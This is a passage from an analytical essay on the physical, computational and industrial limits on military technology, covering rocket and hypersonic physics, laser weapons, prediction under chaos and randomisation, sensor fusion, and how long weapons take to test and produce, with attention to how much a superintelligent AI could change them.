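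Reaching orbit is harder still. Useful payload makes up less than 2% of an orbital rocket's launch mass, according to Caltech's *Tyranny of the Rocket Equation* (2015). The astronaut Don Pettit writes in Smithsonian magazine's *The Tyranny (and Power) of Rocket Travel* that when propellant is 85% of a rocket's mass, building everything else from the remaining 15% is at the edge of what engineers can do.

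The exhaust of a chemical rocket can't be made much faster. It can't carry away more energy than the propellant releases, so its speed can't exceed the square root of twice the energy per kilogram. For hydrogen and oxygen, that limit is 5.2 km/s. CosmosCalc's *The Equation That Defines All Space Travel* lists engine performance figures that work out at 4.4 km/s for the space shuttle's hydrogen engines and about 2.6 km/s for solid boosters. Missiles mostly use solid propellant, because liquid hydrogen boils at −253 °C and a missile may have to wait in a silo or submarine for years. Heating hydrogen with a nuclear reactor could nearly double the shuttle's exhaust speed, and American engineers ran such engines on the ground in the 1960s. But the reactor is heavy and radioactive, so it suits a spacecraft better than a missile.

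Even a much better rocket would not greatly shorten an intercontinental flight. An object moving at about 7.8 km/s just above the atmosphere is in orbit and will not come down unless something slows it. At that speed it covers 10,000 km in about 21 minutes, while an ordinary ballistic missile takes roughly 30. A faster missile would have to keep thrusting towards the Earth throughout the flight to avoid flying off into space, and the propellant needed would make it enormous.

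### Speed in air

An aircraft heats the air it runs into. Where the air comes to rest against the nose, its energy of motion turns into heat, and it reaches what engineers call the stagnation temperature. NASA's *Isentropic Flow Equation Derivations* derives the formula from the conservation of energy. For air it is

stagnation temperature = T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) and M is the Mach number. Fast aircraft fly where T is about 220 K. The formula then gives 396 K (123 °C) at Mach 2, 616 K (343 °C) at Mach 3 and about 1,800 K (1,530 °C) at Mach 6. It treats air as an ideal gas. As NASA explains, the molecules in very hot air vibrate and absorb some of the energy, so the Mach 6 figure is somewhat too high.

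These temperatures largely explain why aircraft stopped getting faster. Ordinary aluminium alloys weaken above roughly 150 °C, which limits an aluminium aircraft to a little over Mach 2. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft that first flew in 1964, cruised at Mach 3.2. According to NASA's *SR-71 Blackbird*, its airframe was almost entirely titanium and other exotic alloys, and fuel made up more than half of its take-off weight. The skin of the closely related YF-12 reached up to 427 °C at sustained speeds of Mach 3. According to 19FortyFive's *Record Smasher*, the manufacturer would not guarantee the SR-71's engines if the air entering them was hotter than 427 °C. By the formula, air at 220 K reaches that temperature at Mach 3.3, which was also the limit Lockheed set for pilots. NASA (2001) reported that the SR-71 and its close relatives were still the only production aircraft able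 to cruise above Mach 3.

The power needed to overcome drag also grows with the cube of the speed in air of a given density, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Flying higher reduces drag, but the wings and engines need enough air to work. Air forces could have paid for titanium fighters despite these limits, but long-range missiles had made the extra speed less valuable.

Missiles can fly faster than aircraft partly because they have to survive the heat of flight only once. Hypersonic cruise missiles use scramjets, engines that burn fuel in air moving through them at supersonic speed. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) explains why scramjets that burn jet fuel stop producing useful thrust at Mach 7 to 8. A kilogram of jet fuel burns with about 15 kg of air, so it adds roughly 2.9 MJ to each kilogram of air. At Mach 8, or 2.4 km/s, the air entering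 the engine already has that much kinetic energy, so burning the fuel speeds it up relatively little.

Hydrogen works at higher speeds than jet fuel. The X-43A, an experimental American vehicle that burned hydrogen, reached almost Mach 9.7 in 2004, but its engine ran for only about ten seconds. The jet-fuelled X-51A flew at about Mach 5 for three and a half minutes in 2013, and in 2022 a successor's engine ran for 327 seconds. Between 2004 and 2022, engineers made hypersonic engines run for much longer but didn't raise their top speed. Better design could extend running times further, since the fuel and air have less than a millisecond to mix and burn inside the engine, and wind tunnels can't fully reproduce the conditions of a long flight.

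Gliders avoid the engine's limit because a rocket accelerates them before they start to glide. After that they can only slow down. Their range depends on the ratio of lift to drag, which is 15 or more for ordinary aircraft but less than 3 for the hypersonic gliders tested by the United States, according to Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons*. In theory, a wedge-shaped glider that rides on its own shock wave could reach a ratio of 6, but the HTV-2, an American glider built on this principle, achieved only 2.6.

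A lift-to-drag ratio of 6 would extend a glider's range considerably but would not solve the problem of heat. Scientific American estimates that it would lower the surface temperature by at most 15%, and the leading edges of gliders flying at Mach 10 or above can exceed 2,000 K. A hot surface radiates heat at a rate that grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so halving the heating lowers the temperature by only 16%. More heat-resistant materials would help, but no known solid withstands much more than 4,000 °C, because solids are held together by the same chemical bonds that limit the energy of explosives.

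Turning at these speeds takes time and reduces range. In one of Scientific American's examples, a glider at Mach 15 takes about seven minutes to turn by 30 degrees. It follows an arc with a radius of about 4,000 km and loses about 450 km of the 3,000 km it might otherwise have flown. *Modelling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2020) also found that gliders take longer to cover intercontinental distances than ballistic missiles on low trajectories, which avoid most of the drag.

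David Wright is an author of all three analyses and doubts that hypersonic weapons are revolutionary, so the analyses are not independent evidence. But the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* also identifies heat as the main remaining challenge. It estimates that 300 hypersonic missiles would cost $17.9 billion to buy and maintain for 20 years, a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvrable warheads. Supporters value the missiles for other reasons. Sayler's *Hypersonic Weapons* quotes the American general John Hyten, who saw them as a way to strike distant, well-defended or fleeting targets when other forces could not. Whether they can do so depends on the opponent's defences as well as on the missiles' speed.

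### Laser beams

A laser beam spreads however well engineers build the laser, because light is a wave. The smallest spot it can make on a distant target has a diameter of about

spot diameter ≈ 2.44 × wavelength × distance / mirror diameter

Many laser weapons use a wavelength of about 1 micrometre. At that wavelength, a laser with a 0.3 m mirror makes a spot about 8 cm wide at 10 km, and one with a 1 m mirror makes a spot about 2.4 m wide at 1,000 km.

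The larger spot has 900 times the area, so the same laser heats it with one 900th of the intensity. A perfect 100-kilowatt beam would deliver about 1.6 kilowatts per square centimetre to the smaller spot, enough to burn through thin metal within seconds. At 1,000 km it would deliver less than 2 watts per square centimetre, about 13 times the intensity of sunlight in space. Matching the shorter-range intensity would take a 90-megawatt laser or a mirror 30 m across. A shorter wavelength would also help, but air absorbs and scatters ultraviolet light much more strongly.

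Air also weakens the beam. If it removes 10% of the remaining power in each kilometre, 35% is left after 10 km. In haze that removes 30% per kilometre, only 3% is left. The air also heats up as it absorbs part of the beam, and the warm air spreads the light like a lens, an effect called thermal blooming. Beyond a certain power, turning up the laser worsens the blooming so much that less light reaches the target. Crosswinds reduce the blooming by carrying the heated air away.

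Turbulence also distorts the beam. According to New Atlas' *The day of the tactical laser weapon arrives*, modern systems correct for this by measuring the air with a reference laser and adjusting the main beam. BGR's *Israel's Powerful 'Iron Beam' Laser Is Going Airborne* reports that Israel's laser reduces distortion by using hundreds of coin-sized beams. But diffraction would spread a separate coin-sized beam, starting 2.5 cm wide, to about a metre at 10 km. To make a small spot at that distance, the system would have to keep the beams' waves in step so that they behaved like one wide beam.

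The laser itself also produces heat. If a 300-kilowatt laser turns a third of its electricity into light, it produces 600 kilowatts of waste heat. Ten seconds of firing would produce enough waste heat to warm 36 kg of water by 40 °C, and the crew must get rid of that heat before they can keep firing. More efficient lasers would reduce this problem, and DiMascio and Feickert's *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* describes a Pentagon initiative to improve efficiency and beam quality.

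Laser power can increase much more than laser focus can improve. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2024 Pentagon plan to increase power from about 150 kilowatts to 500 kilowatts between 2025 and 2030, while making the systems smaller and lighter. *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that a 300-kilowatt laser took part in a demonstration in New Mexico in June 2026. *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons It Can Put On Any Vehicle* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Army now wants modular lasers that don't depend on a particular vehicle. AI could help with all of this by improving cooling, tracking and correction for atmospheric distortion. This would improve defences against drones and rockets a few kilometres away, but a small laser still couldn't destroy missiles 1,000 km away.

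### Large changes near a physical limit

Weapons close to physical limits sometimes can no longer change war very much. No designer can cut a missile's flight time over 10,000 km from 30 minutes to five, because the missile would have to average 33 km/s, so governments will keep some warning of an ordinary intercontinental attack if their sensors work. But a weapon close to its limit in speed may still be far from its limits in other respects.

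The clearest example is cost, which can fall without any improvement in physical performance. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket burns kerosene, with an exhaust speed of about 3 km/s, much lower than the space shuttle's. Yet SpaceX puts a kilogram into orbit for a small fraction of what it cost on the shuttle, mainly because it reuses its boosters. For lasers, SlashGear's *'Changes The Rules': Israel's Iron Beam Laser Deployed For The First Time* compares a few cents of electricity per shot with up to $100,000 for an interceptor missile. The comparison leaves out the price of the laser. Even so, if lasers reliably destroyed cheap drones, defenders could afford to fight large swarms without any advance in beam physics.

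Materials also have much more room to improve than propellants, which have almost none. The strongest carbon fibres on sale withstand a pull of about 7 gigapascals, while tiny flakes of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, have withstood about 130 in laboratories. Nobody can yet make large structures that strong. But if better materials halved the structural weight of the single-stage missile in the earlier example, which could carry nothing, about 5% of its launch mass would be available for a warhead.

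Small gains also multiply. An aircraft's range is the product of several factors, so improving three of them by 20% each would increase the range by 73%. A modest gain can matter a great deal if it gets a weapon past an opponent's defences. Wright and Tracy estimate that a missile must begin its final dive at Mach 9 to 10 to evade the latest Patriot interceptors. A cruise missile flying at Mach 7 is vulnerable to them, but one that flew 40% faster might not be.

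McCabe, a retired US Air Force Reserve officer, wrote in 2015 that manned combat aircraft might have nearly reached the limits of what is technically feasible. He made exceptions for microwave weapons, electromagnetic pulses and attacks on computer networks, none of which requires a faster aircraft. He may have been right about aircraft, but the cheap drones used in Ukraine still changed war without more powerful explosives or batteries, as guided bombs had before them.

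### Could undiscovered physics remove the limits?

All these estimates depend on the known laws of physics. In 1890, an expert who used the strength of chemical bonds to estimate how much explosives could improve might have allowed for a fivefold improvement. In 1945, the uranium that fissioned in the Hiroshima bomb released about 19 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT.

Today's physics is certainly incomplete. Physicists attribute about 95% of the energy in the universe to dark matter and dark energy, but they don't know what either is. They also have no accepted theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. A superintelligence might find a better theory, perhaps partly from existing data, and nobody can predict what weapons that theory would permit.

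The main reason to doubt that such weapons will follow is that the strongest evidence for dark matter and dark energy comes from galaxies and the expansion of the universe. Radioactivity, by contrast, was a puzzle that scientists could study on a laboratory bench. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gave off enough heat every hour to melt more than its own weight in ice, with no known source for the energy. Physicists have also tested the behaviour of light, electrons and nuclei in great detail, and a force strong enough to power a weapon made of ordinary matter would probably have disturbed some of those experiments.

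However, experimenters can misinterpret their own results. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of its nuclei, but concluded that they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but almost nobody followed this up. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the decisive chemical evidence in December 1938. A superintelligent reader of the 1934 papers might have recognised fission four years sooner.

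Fission also didn't require a new fundamental law. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks, using an existing model of the nucleus and Einstein's relation between mass and energy. High-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at temperatures most physicists had thought too high, were a similar surprise in 1986. Neither discovery broke the conservation of energy. Surprises like these, in which known laws permit something nobody had worked out, seem more likely than the overthrow of those laws. New theories can also impose limits, as relativity did when it ruled out sending anything faster than light.

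The atomic bomb also depended on a lucky fact about uranium. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons on average, which can split further nuclei. If it released fewer than one, there would be no chain reaction, and fission would have had little practical use. Very few of the processes that release nuclear energy can sustain themselves in this way.

A weapon based on unknown physics is therefore possible but unlikely, and planners can't estimate the odds with any precision. If scientists had recognised fission in 1934, governments would have had the idea of a bomb several years earlier. They would still have had to produce the uranium or plutonium for it, and the United States employed more than 100,000 people to do that during the war.

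## Limits on prediction and computation

Even an army with the best weapons that physics allows has to know where to aim them. Suppose a general wants to know where an enemy tank division will be in ten days. The enemy commander may not have decided yet, in which case the information doesn't exist. The division's progress may depend on rain and breakdowns, and small errors in today's data may grow until the forecast is useless. Or the general may already have enough photographs and radio intercepts to work out the answer, but no computer could combine them in time.

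These obstacles have different remedies, though people often group them together as "uncertainty". Sensors and spies can supply missing information once it exists. More precise measurements delay the point at which errors make a forecast useless. Large calculations need faster computers or better methods, which an AI might invent without new instruments.

### Guessing an opponent's choice

Fearon gives the example of a general who deliberately denies an AI information by tossing a coin in private to choose where to attack. Someone who knew exactly how the coin left the general's hand could in principle predict how it would land. Fearon answers in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the AI would not have those measurements. He claims only that the attack stays unpredictable until the order goes out.

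Game theorists call a plan that sets the odds of each move and leaves the rest to chance a mixed strategy. Take an attacker who can advance by a north road or a south road, against a defender who can guard only one. The attack succeeds if the road is unguarded and fails otherwise. If the attacker goes north with probability p and the defender guards the north road with probability q, then

chance of success = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

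If an attacker chooses between two options by tossing a fair coin, the defender has a 50% chance of guessing the choice correctly, whatever method the defender uses. A perfect reasoner would do no better than a defender who also tosses a coin.

Reasoning helps a defender more when one road is better for the attacker than the other. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unguarded north road, 60% of the time on an unguarded south road, and never on a guarded road. If a naive defender guards each road half the time, the attacker should always go north and will succeed 45% of the time. A skilled defender guards the north road 60% of the time, which limits the attacker to 36% on either road. The attacker can guarantee that 36% by choosing at random and going north only 40% of the time, although the north road is better. The skilled defender therefore lowers the attacker's success rate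 by nine percentage points without predicting which road the attacker will take.

Observation changes the attacker's chance of success much more. If the defender in the example of the two equal roads has a sensor that identifies the attacker's road correctly 90% of the time, and a reserve that can reach either road, that chance falls from 50% to 10%. But the warning has to come early enough. If the column needs six hours to arrive and the reserve needs four to get into position, the defender has two hours to interpret the sensor's data. The sensor would be useless if the analysis took three hours, but an AI that cut this to five minutes would let the reserve get into position in time. The attacker could respond by sending a decoy column down the other road, and if the sensor couldn't tell the two columns apart, the attacker's chance would return to 50%.

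Randomisation therefore puts a firm limit on prediction, but only between the coin toss and the first visible movement. People who try to be unpredictable without a coin or similar aid usually fail. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that guessed which of two options a person would choose next. It was right about 53% of the time over nearly 10,000 guesses, because people fall into patterns without noticing.

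The largest operations leave little room for random choice. The Allies could not choose between Normandy and Pas-de-Calais on the eve of the 1944 invasion, because they had spent months preparing for particular beaches. They relied on deception instead, and British planners convinced the Germans to expect the landing at Pas-de-Calais (Geist and Blumenthal 2019, *Military Deception*). An opponent can steal or infer a plan that has existed for months, so a superintelligent analyst would have had far more information to work with than in Fearon's coin example.

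Weisiger adds that a military AI may itself be partly predictable. Today's systems solve hard problems but also make basic mistakes, so he expects a newly deployed military AI to have blind spots that opponents would look for. More capable systems may have fewer blind spots, but their makers can't be sure they have found them all before a war.

When information is missing, planners must also choose a rule for making decisions, and intelligence can't settle that choice. Suppose a planner expects an attack on either a port or an airfield and can protect only one. Losing the port would do 100 units of damage, and losing the airfield would do 30. If the planner guesses that the port has a 20% chance of being the target, the expected loss is 20 units from leaving the port open and 24 from leaving the airfield open, so the planner protects the airfield. A planner with no basis for such a guess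 might prepare for the worst outcome and protect the port. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that neither rule counts as more intelligent in decision theory. According to the paper, general reasoning ability belongs to an earlier step, listing the possibilities. An AI could help a great deal with that step, for instance by noticing that the enemy might attack the railway instead.

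### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If errors double every d days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays useful until the error reaches the largest size E that the user can tolerate:

prediction horizon = d × log₂(E / e)

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. Data a thousand times more precise would allow about ten more doublings, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000, and would extend the forecast by about 15 days. Data a million times more precise would extend it by only about 30 days. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) states the general result that any system in which errors grow exponentially has a finite prediction horizon if observers measure it with finite precision, even if nothing in the system is random.

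Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains why no amount of intelligence can remove the limits on prediction. Every instrument has limited precision, and quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurement even in principle. The paper reports that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place. Forecasters have extended this range by roughly a day per decade, using enormously more computing power each time. Even that slow progress may eventually stop. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz calculated that errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms, which would limit forecasts to two or three weeks however good the data were.

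A weather forecast only a day or two ahead can still make a large difference to a military operation. Neither side could have predicted the weather for the Normandy landing a month ahead, but the Allies needed only a short-range forecast. They postponed the landing by a day because of a storm, and their forecasters then predicted a short break in the weather for 6 June. German forecasters had far fewer reports from the Atlantic and expected the storm to continue, so several senior officers were away from their posts when the Allies landed.

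Chaos also matters little over the time a battle takes. A ballistic missile's flight lasts half an hour, and astronomers can say days in advance when a satellite will pass overhead. Chaos limits long-range political forecasts far more. Fearon compares forecasting a war years ahead to predicting whether it will rain in Beijing on a particular day many months away. This is only an analogy, because nobody has measured how fast forecast errors double in politics.

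An AI could give odds instead of a definite answer, as weather forecasters do. Fearon objects that wars between nuclear powers provide no test data, so people would struggle to tell whether the AI's odds were better than anyone else's or badly misleading. Governments could check its record on thousands of smaller questions, such as elections and border clashes. A good record would be some reason to trust it, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to a nuclear crisis.

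According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in such domains because reliable information is limited. It cites an argument by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that even very capable AI may not do much better than human experts at many such practical tasks. The mathematics of chaos implies diminishing returns, but it doesn't show that human experts are already close to the limit of what is achievable, which would need separate evidence for each task.

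Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay object that prediction is the wrong test of intelligence. People cope with storms partly by building houses that survive them, and a good pinball player keeps the ball in the part of the table where its path stays manageable. A chaotic system can also be easy to steer, since a small push has large effects later. In the 1980s NASA used small engine burns and repeated passes by the Moon to send the satellite ISEE-3 to a comet it wasn't designed to visit.

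Steering requires repeated measurement and correction, however, and NASA had no opponent. An enemy would notice the effects of a push and counter it. In war, planning for many outcomes is a more useful response to unpredictability. An AI that can't forecast the weather three weeks ahead can still prepare one attack for rain and another for sunshine, if its side has the forces and supplies for both.

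### Combining many observations

Sensor fusion combines many uncertain observations into one picture of where things are. If six satellite photographs, taken a few minutes apart, show the same 20 identical trucks driving across open ground, a computer tracking each truck has to work out which dot in one photograph matches which dot in the next. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match the trucks between two photographs, and about 10⁹² ways to match them across all six.

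If distance between dots were all that mattered, a standard method could match each pair of photographs in a few thousand steps. But a truck's speed and heading carry over from one photograph to the next, so the matches depend on each other, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. Bremermann's limit is an estimate by physicists of the maximum rate at which any matter could process information. Even at that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth would need about three billion years to check every history, processing only one bit for each.

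Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, built a wider argument on problems like this in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In the 1990s, American commanders predicted that they would soon be able to find and track anything that moved on the Earth's surface. According to a review in *Insight Turkey*, Geist traces such hopes back to SAGE, an American air-defence computer network of the 1950s. He thinks they keep failing for reasons that better computers won't remove.

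*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), another review, sets out Geist's two reasons. One is computational. Many different situations on the battlefield could produce the same sensor data. More sensors rule some of them out, but each new observation has to fit with all the others. The work of checking this grows faster than the supply of computing power, so an answer could take too long to compute to be of military use.

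Data may also be wrong. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and that theory has to come from outside the reports. For example, an analyst might receive ten reports that a tank battalion is near a certain bridge, each from a source that is four times as likely to report this if it's true as if it's false. Starting from even odds, ten independent reports raise the odds that the battalion is there to about a million to one. If all ten come from a single source, the odds are only four to one. During the Second World War, a double agent known as Garbo sent Germany reports from 27 agents he had invented. An AI might have noticed that they all wrote alike, but only if it was checking whether the agents were real.

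Fearon reads Geist as claiming that, because of these results, it is certain that no AI will be able to solve the sensor-fusion problems that a disarming nuclear strike would require. Geist later wrote a RAND working paper with Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which offers a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI. According to Fearon, some of these limits come from computational complexity (how quickly the work grows with the size of a problem) and the others from the laws of physics.

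*From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a longer list of limits for superintelligence. It includes physical limits on computers, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and treats ignorance and the finite precision of measurement as a separate kind of limit. Ignorance matters in war because a planner with plenty of computing power can still lack a key piece of information, such as a photograph of a target.

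### Good enough answers

*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI, which is an objection to the title of *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. The theory's results mostly describe methods that must solve every version of a problem exactly, as the problem grows without limit, but an army only has to solve the versions it encounters.

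Lin, who admires Geist's book, makes the same point more carefully. The intractability results concern the worst possible battlefield, and a system might perform well on typical ones. In the truck example, a truck can travel only a limited distance in a few minutes. If each truck could have reached only two of the positions in the next photograph, there would be at most about a million ways to match the two photographs instead of 2.4 × 10¹⁸. A tracking program can also keep the few hundred most likely histories at each step and drop the rest, although it may drop the true one.

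Lin's other reply is that approximate answers often suffice. For a supply truck that has to visit a set of outposts and return, a method from 1976 quickly finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that detours don't shorten the trip. Most supply officers would accept such a route. An approximation helps less when each error does serious harm. Being right about 19 trucks out of 20 is usually good enough for a tracker, but not if the truck it gets wrong carries a nuclear missile.

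Lin adds a condition to both replies: the designers must understand the problem well enough to know that the worst case won't occur. In war, an opponent tries to cause the worst case. If decoys and dust raised the number of places each truck might be from two to six, the upper bound on matches would rise from a million to almost 4 × 10¹⁵. Geist and Blumenthal warn that enemies could study the approximations in a fusion program and feed it the data that mislead it most. They add that wrong assumptions produce wrong conclusions even in a superintelligent system. But decoys cost money, and the enemy may not know which program it has to fool.

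Complexity theory alone therefore can't prove that an AI will fail to track a particular set of targets, but it shows that no method is likely to guarantee success against every arrangement an enemy might devise. Geist's argument about unreliable data is harder to answer, because better algorithms can't reveal that all the sources are misleading in the same way. More varied sensors can help, since fooling a camera, a radar and a microphone at once is harder than fooling any one of them.

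### Predicting better than the opponent

None of these limits stops one side from reasoning better than the other. Chess remains unsolved because it has too many possible games for any computer to search, yet chess programs have beaten the best human players for two decades. But both sides in chess can see the whole board, so poker is a closer comparison to war. In 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won clearly. It had computed a better mixture of bets and bluffs than they used, much as the skilled defender chose better odds for guarding the roads, and it did so without seeing their cards or predicting their bluffs.

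The poker program Libratus won an average of about a seventh of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards. In any single hand, luck mattered far more than this advantage. The same arithmetic applies to fighting. A side with a 55% chance of winning each engagement has about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 separate, equally important ones, but only a 55% chance if everything depends on one.

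An AI's advantage in prediction should therefore matter most in campaigns of many small decisions, such as routing supplies or assigning drones to targets, where a side can try again after a mistake. It would matter less for a single gamble against an opponent who has had time to prepare. The engagements in the example are also independent, which real ones often aren't. If all 101 plans rely on the same false assumption, the AI could lose most of the engagements.

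## The time needed to test and manufacture a new weapon

A new missile has to pass through laboratories, test ranges and factories, which usually takes more than a decade, whereas software that predicts or plans better can reach every headquarters within hours. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The 43 that had delivered a first usable capability took 11 years on average to do so, and 17 that had not yet delivered one expected to take more than 12. GAO counts from the formal start of a programme until some units have the weapon and can operate it, so these figures exclude earlier research and later mass production.

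### From idea to fielded force

The table lists the steps needed to turn an AI's proposal for a new anti-ship missile into a weapon that a navy can rely on. In practice the steps overlap.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reading, theory, choosing experiments | Making samples and measuring them |
| Design | Nearly all of it | Very little |
| Prototypes | Drawings, instructions for machine tools | Casting, machining and assembling parts |
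| Testing | Planning trials, analysing results | Flights, heat and vibration tests, ageing |
| Tooling | Layout of the production line | Building machines and adjusting them until parts fit |
| Materials | Finding suppliers and substitutes | Mining, refining, building chemical plants |
| Production | Scheduling, spotting defects | Filling motors, making chips, assembly |
| Training | Software operators, simulators for crews | Exercises with real units |

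AI has most to offer in research and design, partly because people find it hard to master everything relevant. About a decade ago, the Atlantic Council's *The bureaucratic and technological challenges in speeding up weapons development* cited the economist Benjamin Jones's finding that inventors were making their first inventions later in life, specialising more narrowly and relying more on teams. Knowledge is also scattered. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites a study of important new materials, which found that discovery was more than 50% slower on average when the researchers who knew the necessary ideas were several acquaintances apart. An AI that had read the relevant literature could combine those ideas without waiting for the researchers to meet.

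Chemistry and machinery do more to limit the speed of the later steps. The propellant in a solid rocket motor takes days to harden, and an advanced chip takes about three months to manufacture. An AI might suggest a propellant that hardens faster, but the new propellant would also need testing.

### Amdahl's law and a 24-year programme

The work that AI can't speed up sets a minimum duration for a weapon programme, as Amdahl's law describes. The F-22 programme took 24 years. If, for illustration, half of a programme that long were intellectual work, thinking ten times faster would cut that half from 12 years to 1.2, and the whole programme to 13.2 years. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the other 12 years. The time saved depends heavily on the real share of intellectual work, which nobody has measured.

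| Share that is intellectual work | Duration with tenfold faster thinking | Duration with infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.6 years | 18 years |
| 50% | 13.2 years | 12 years |
| 75% | 7.8 years | 6 years |
| 90% | 4.6 years | 2.4 years |

A government at war can also shorten the physical work by running tests side by side, ordering materials before the design is final and accepting more accidents. If this halved the time for physical work from 12 years to six, the programme would take 18 years without AI and 7.2 years with AI that made the thinking ten times faster.

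Simpler weapons already take much less time to develop. Suppose a drone takes two years, and half of that is thinking. If AI cut the thinking to about a month, the drone would take about 13 months, and over a decade a force could go through nine generations of drones instead of five. Starting with proven technology also helps a lot. The F-15EX, an updated version of a 1970s fighter, went into full production within five years, according to GAO. But 18 of the 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast track between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technology, and few of those have moved nearly as fast.

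Amdahl's law treats physical work as fixed, but bad designs create extra physical work. In November 2025 the US Navy cut its planned Constellation-class frigates from 20 to two after years of unstable design. GAO had earlier urged the Navy to consider finishing the design before building the second ship. A better designer might have settled the design before construction started. If the 12 physical years in the example consist of six two-year rounds of building and testing, an AI that got the weapon right in three rounds would save six years, even if each round still took two years.

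### When simulation can replace trials

Since the United States stopped nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories have used simulations, smaller experiments and inspections to judge whether existing warheads still work. This works because they have data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions and because today's warheads stay close to tested designs. Even so, Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, report that modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

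AI can make simulations much faster when it has enough data to learn from. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, runs up to 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations. Generous and colleagues calculate that improvements in computer hardware alone would not have achieved this speed until 2045. But the model learned from nearly four decades of global weather records, and nobody has comparable records of hypersonic missiles flying through an enemy's defences.

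Their other examples include an AI system that calculated that almost 400,000 new inorganic compounds should be stable. Finding that many would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate of discovery. When the system's developers announced the results in 2023, other laboratories had made only 736 of its predicted structures. A stable compound may still be too brittle for armour or impossible to produce in sheets.

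Engines are easier to judge because engineers can test them quickly on a stand. In 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 fired a small rocket engine designed by its software. The company said that going from the final specification to manufacturing took less than two weeks. The test shows that automated design can produce working hardware, but a short firing on the ground cannot establish whether an engine will survive vibration, storage and flight. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They added that a state with such a breakthrough would keep it secret.

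The cost of testing ideas matters as much as the cost of generating them. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring numbers, a possible route to breaking codes, for a few hundred dollars. A small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars on one promising idea. At the AI agents' price, the search can be worthwhile even if nearly every idea fails. If each idea instead needed a $10 million flight test, a thousand attempts would cost $10 billion. The cost of testing some weapons falls between these extremes. For example, engineers can test a shaped charge, an explosive that drives a jet of metal through armour, by firing it at a steel plate.

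Statistics also set a minimum number of trials. To be confident at level C that a weapon works at least a fraction R of the time, testers who see no failures need

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 90% confidence that a missile works at least 90% of the time takes 22 successful flights in a row. Showing that it works at least 99% of the time takes 230. At one flight a month, the first series takes almost two years and the second about 19 years. Testing motors and seekers separately reduces the number of full flights needed, as does relying on a simulation. But testers need some real trials to check whether the simulation is accurate, and it can't include an enemy jammer that nobody on their side knows about.

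Testing how a weapon ages is also slow, because a missile may sit in storage for 20 years before anyone fires it. Engineers speed up the test by heating the missile, using the rule of thumb that chemical reactions go twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. By this rule, 20 years of ageing takes 15 months at 40 °C above normal storage temperature. The heat can also cause reactions that would never happen in ordinary storage, so the result is only an estimate.

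### How fast factories have expanded

Artillery shells are a good test of how quickly industry can expand, because the design is old and governments badly wanted more. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States made 14,500 155 mm shells a month. By June 2025 it made 40,000, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Officials then expected to reach 100,000 only a few months after their October deadline, but output in March 2026 was 36,000, according to Army Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155 mm ammo production* (2026). Even up to June 2025, production had doubled only about every 27 months.

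Manufacturing problems limited shell production more than a lack of money did. Vandiver (2026) reports that the Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general blamed much of the shortfall on a $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, which had not produced a single shell that met Army specifications. Its operator has since agreed to finish the work with its own money, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). The supply of metal shell bodies now limits production. A new plant in Kansas can eventually fill 12,000 shells a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*, but it needs forged bodies to fill. An AI might have diagnosed the trouble at Mesquite sooner, since making new machines work together is partly an engineering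 problem.

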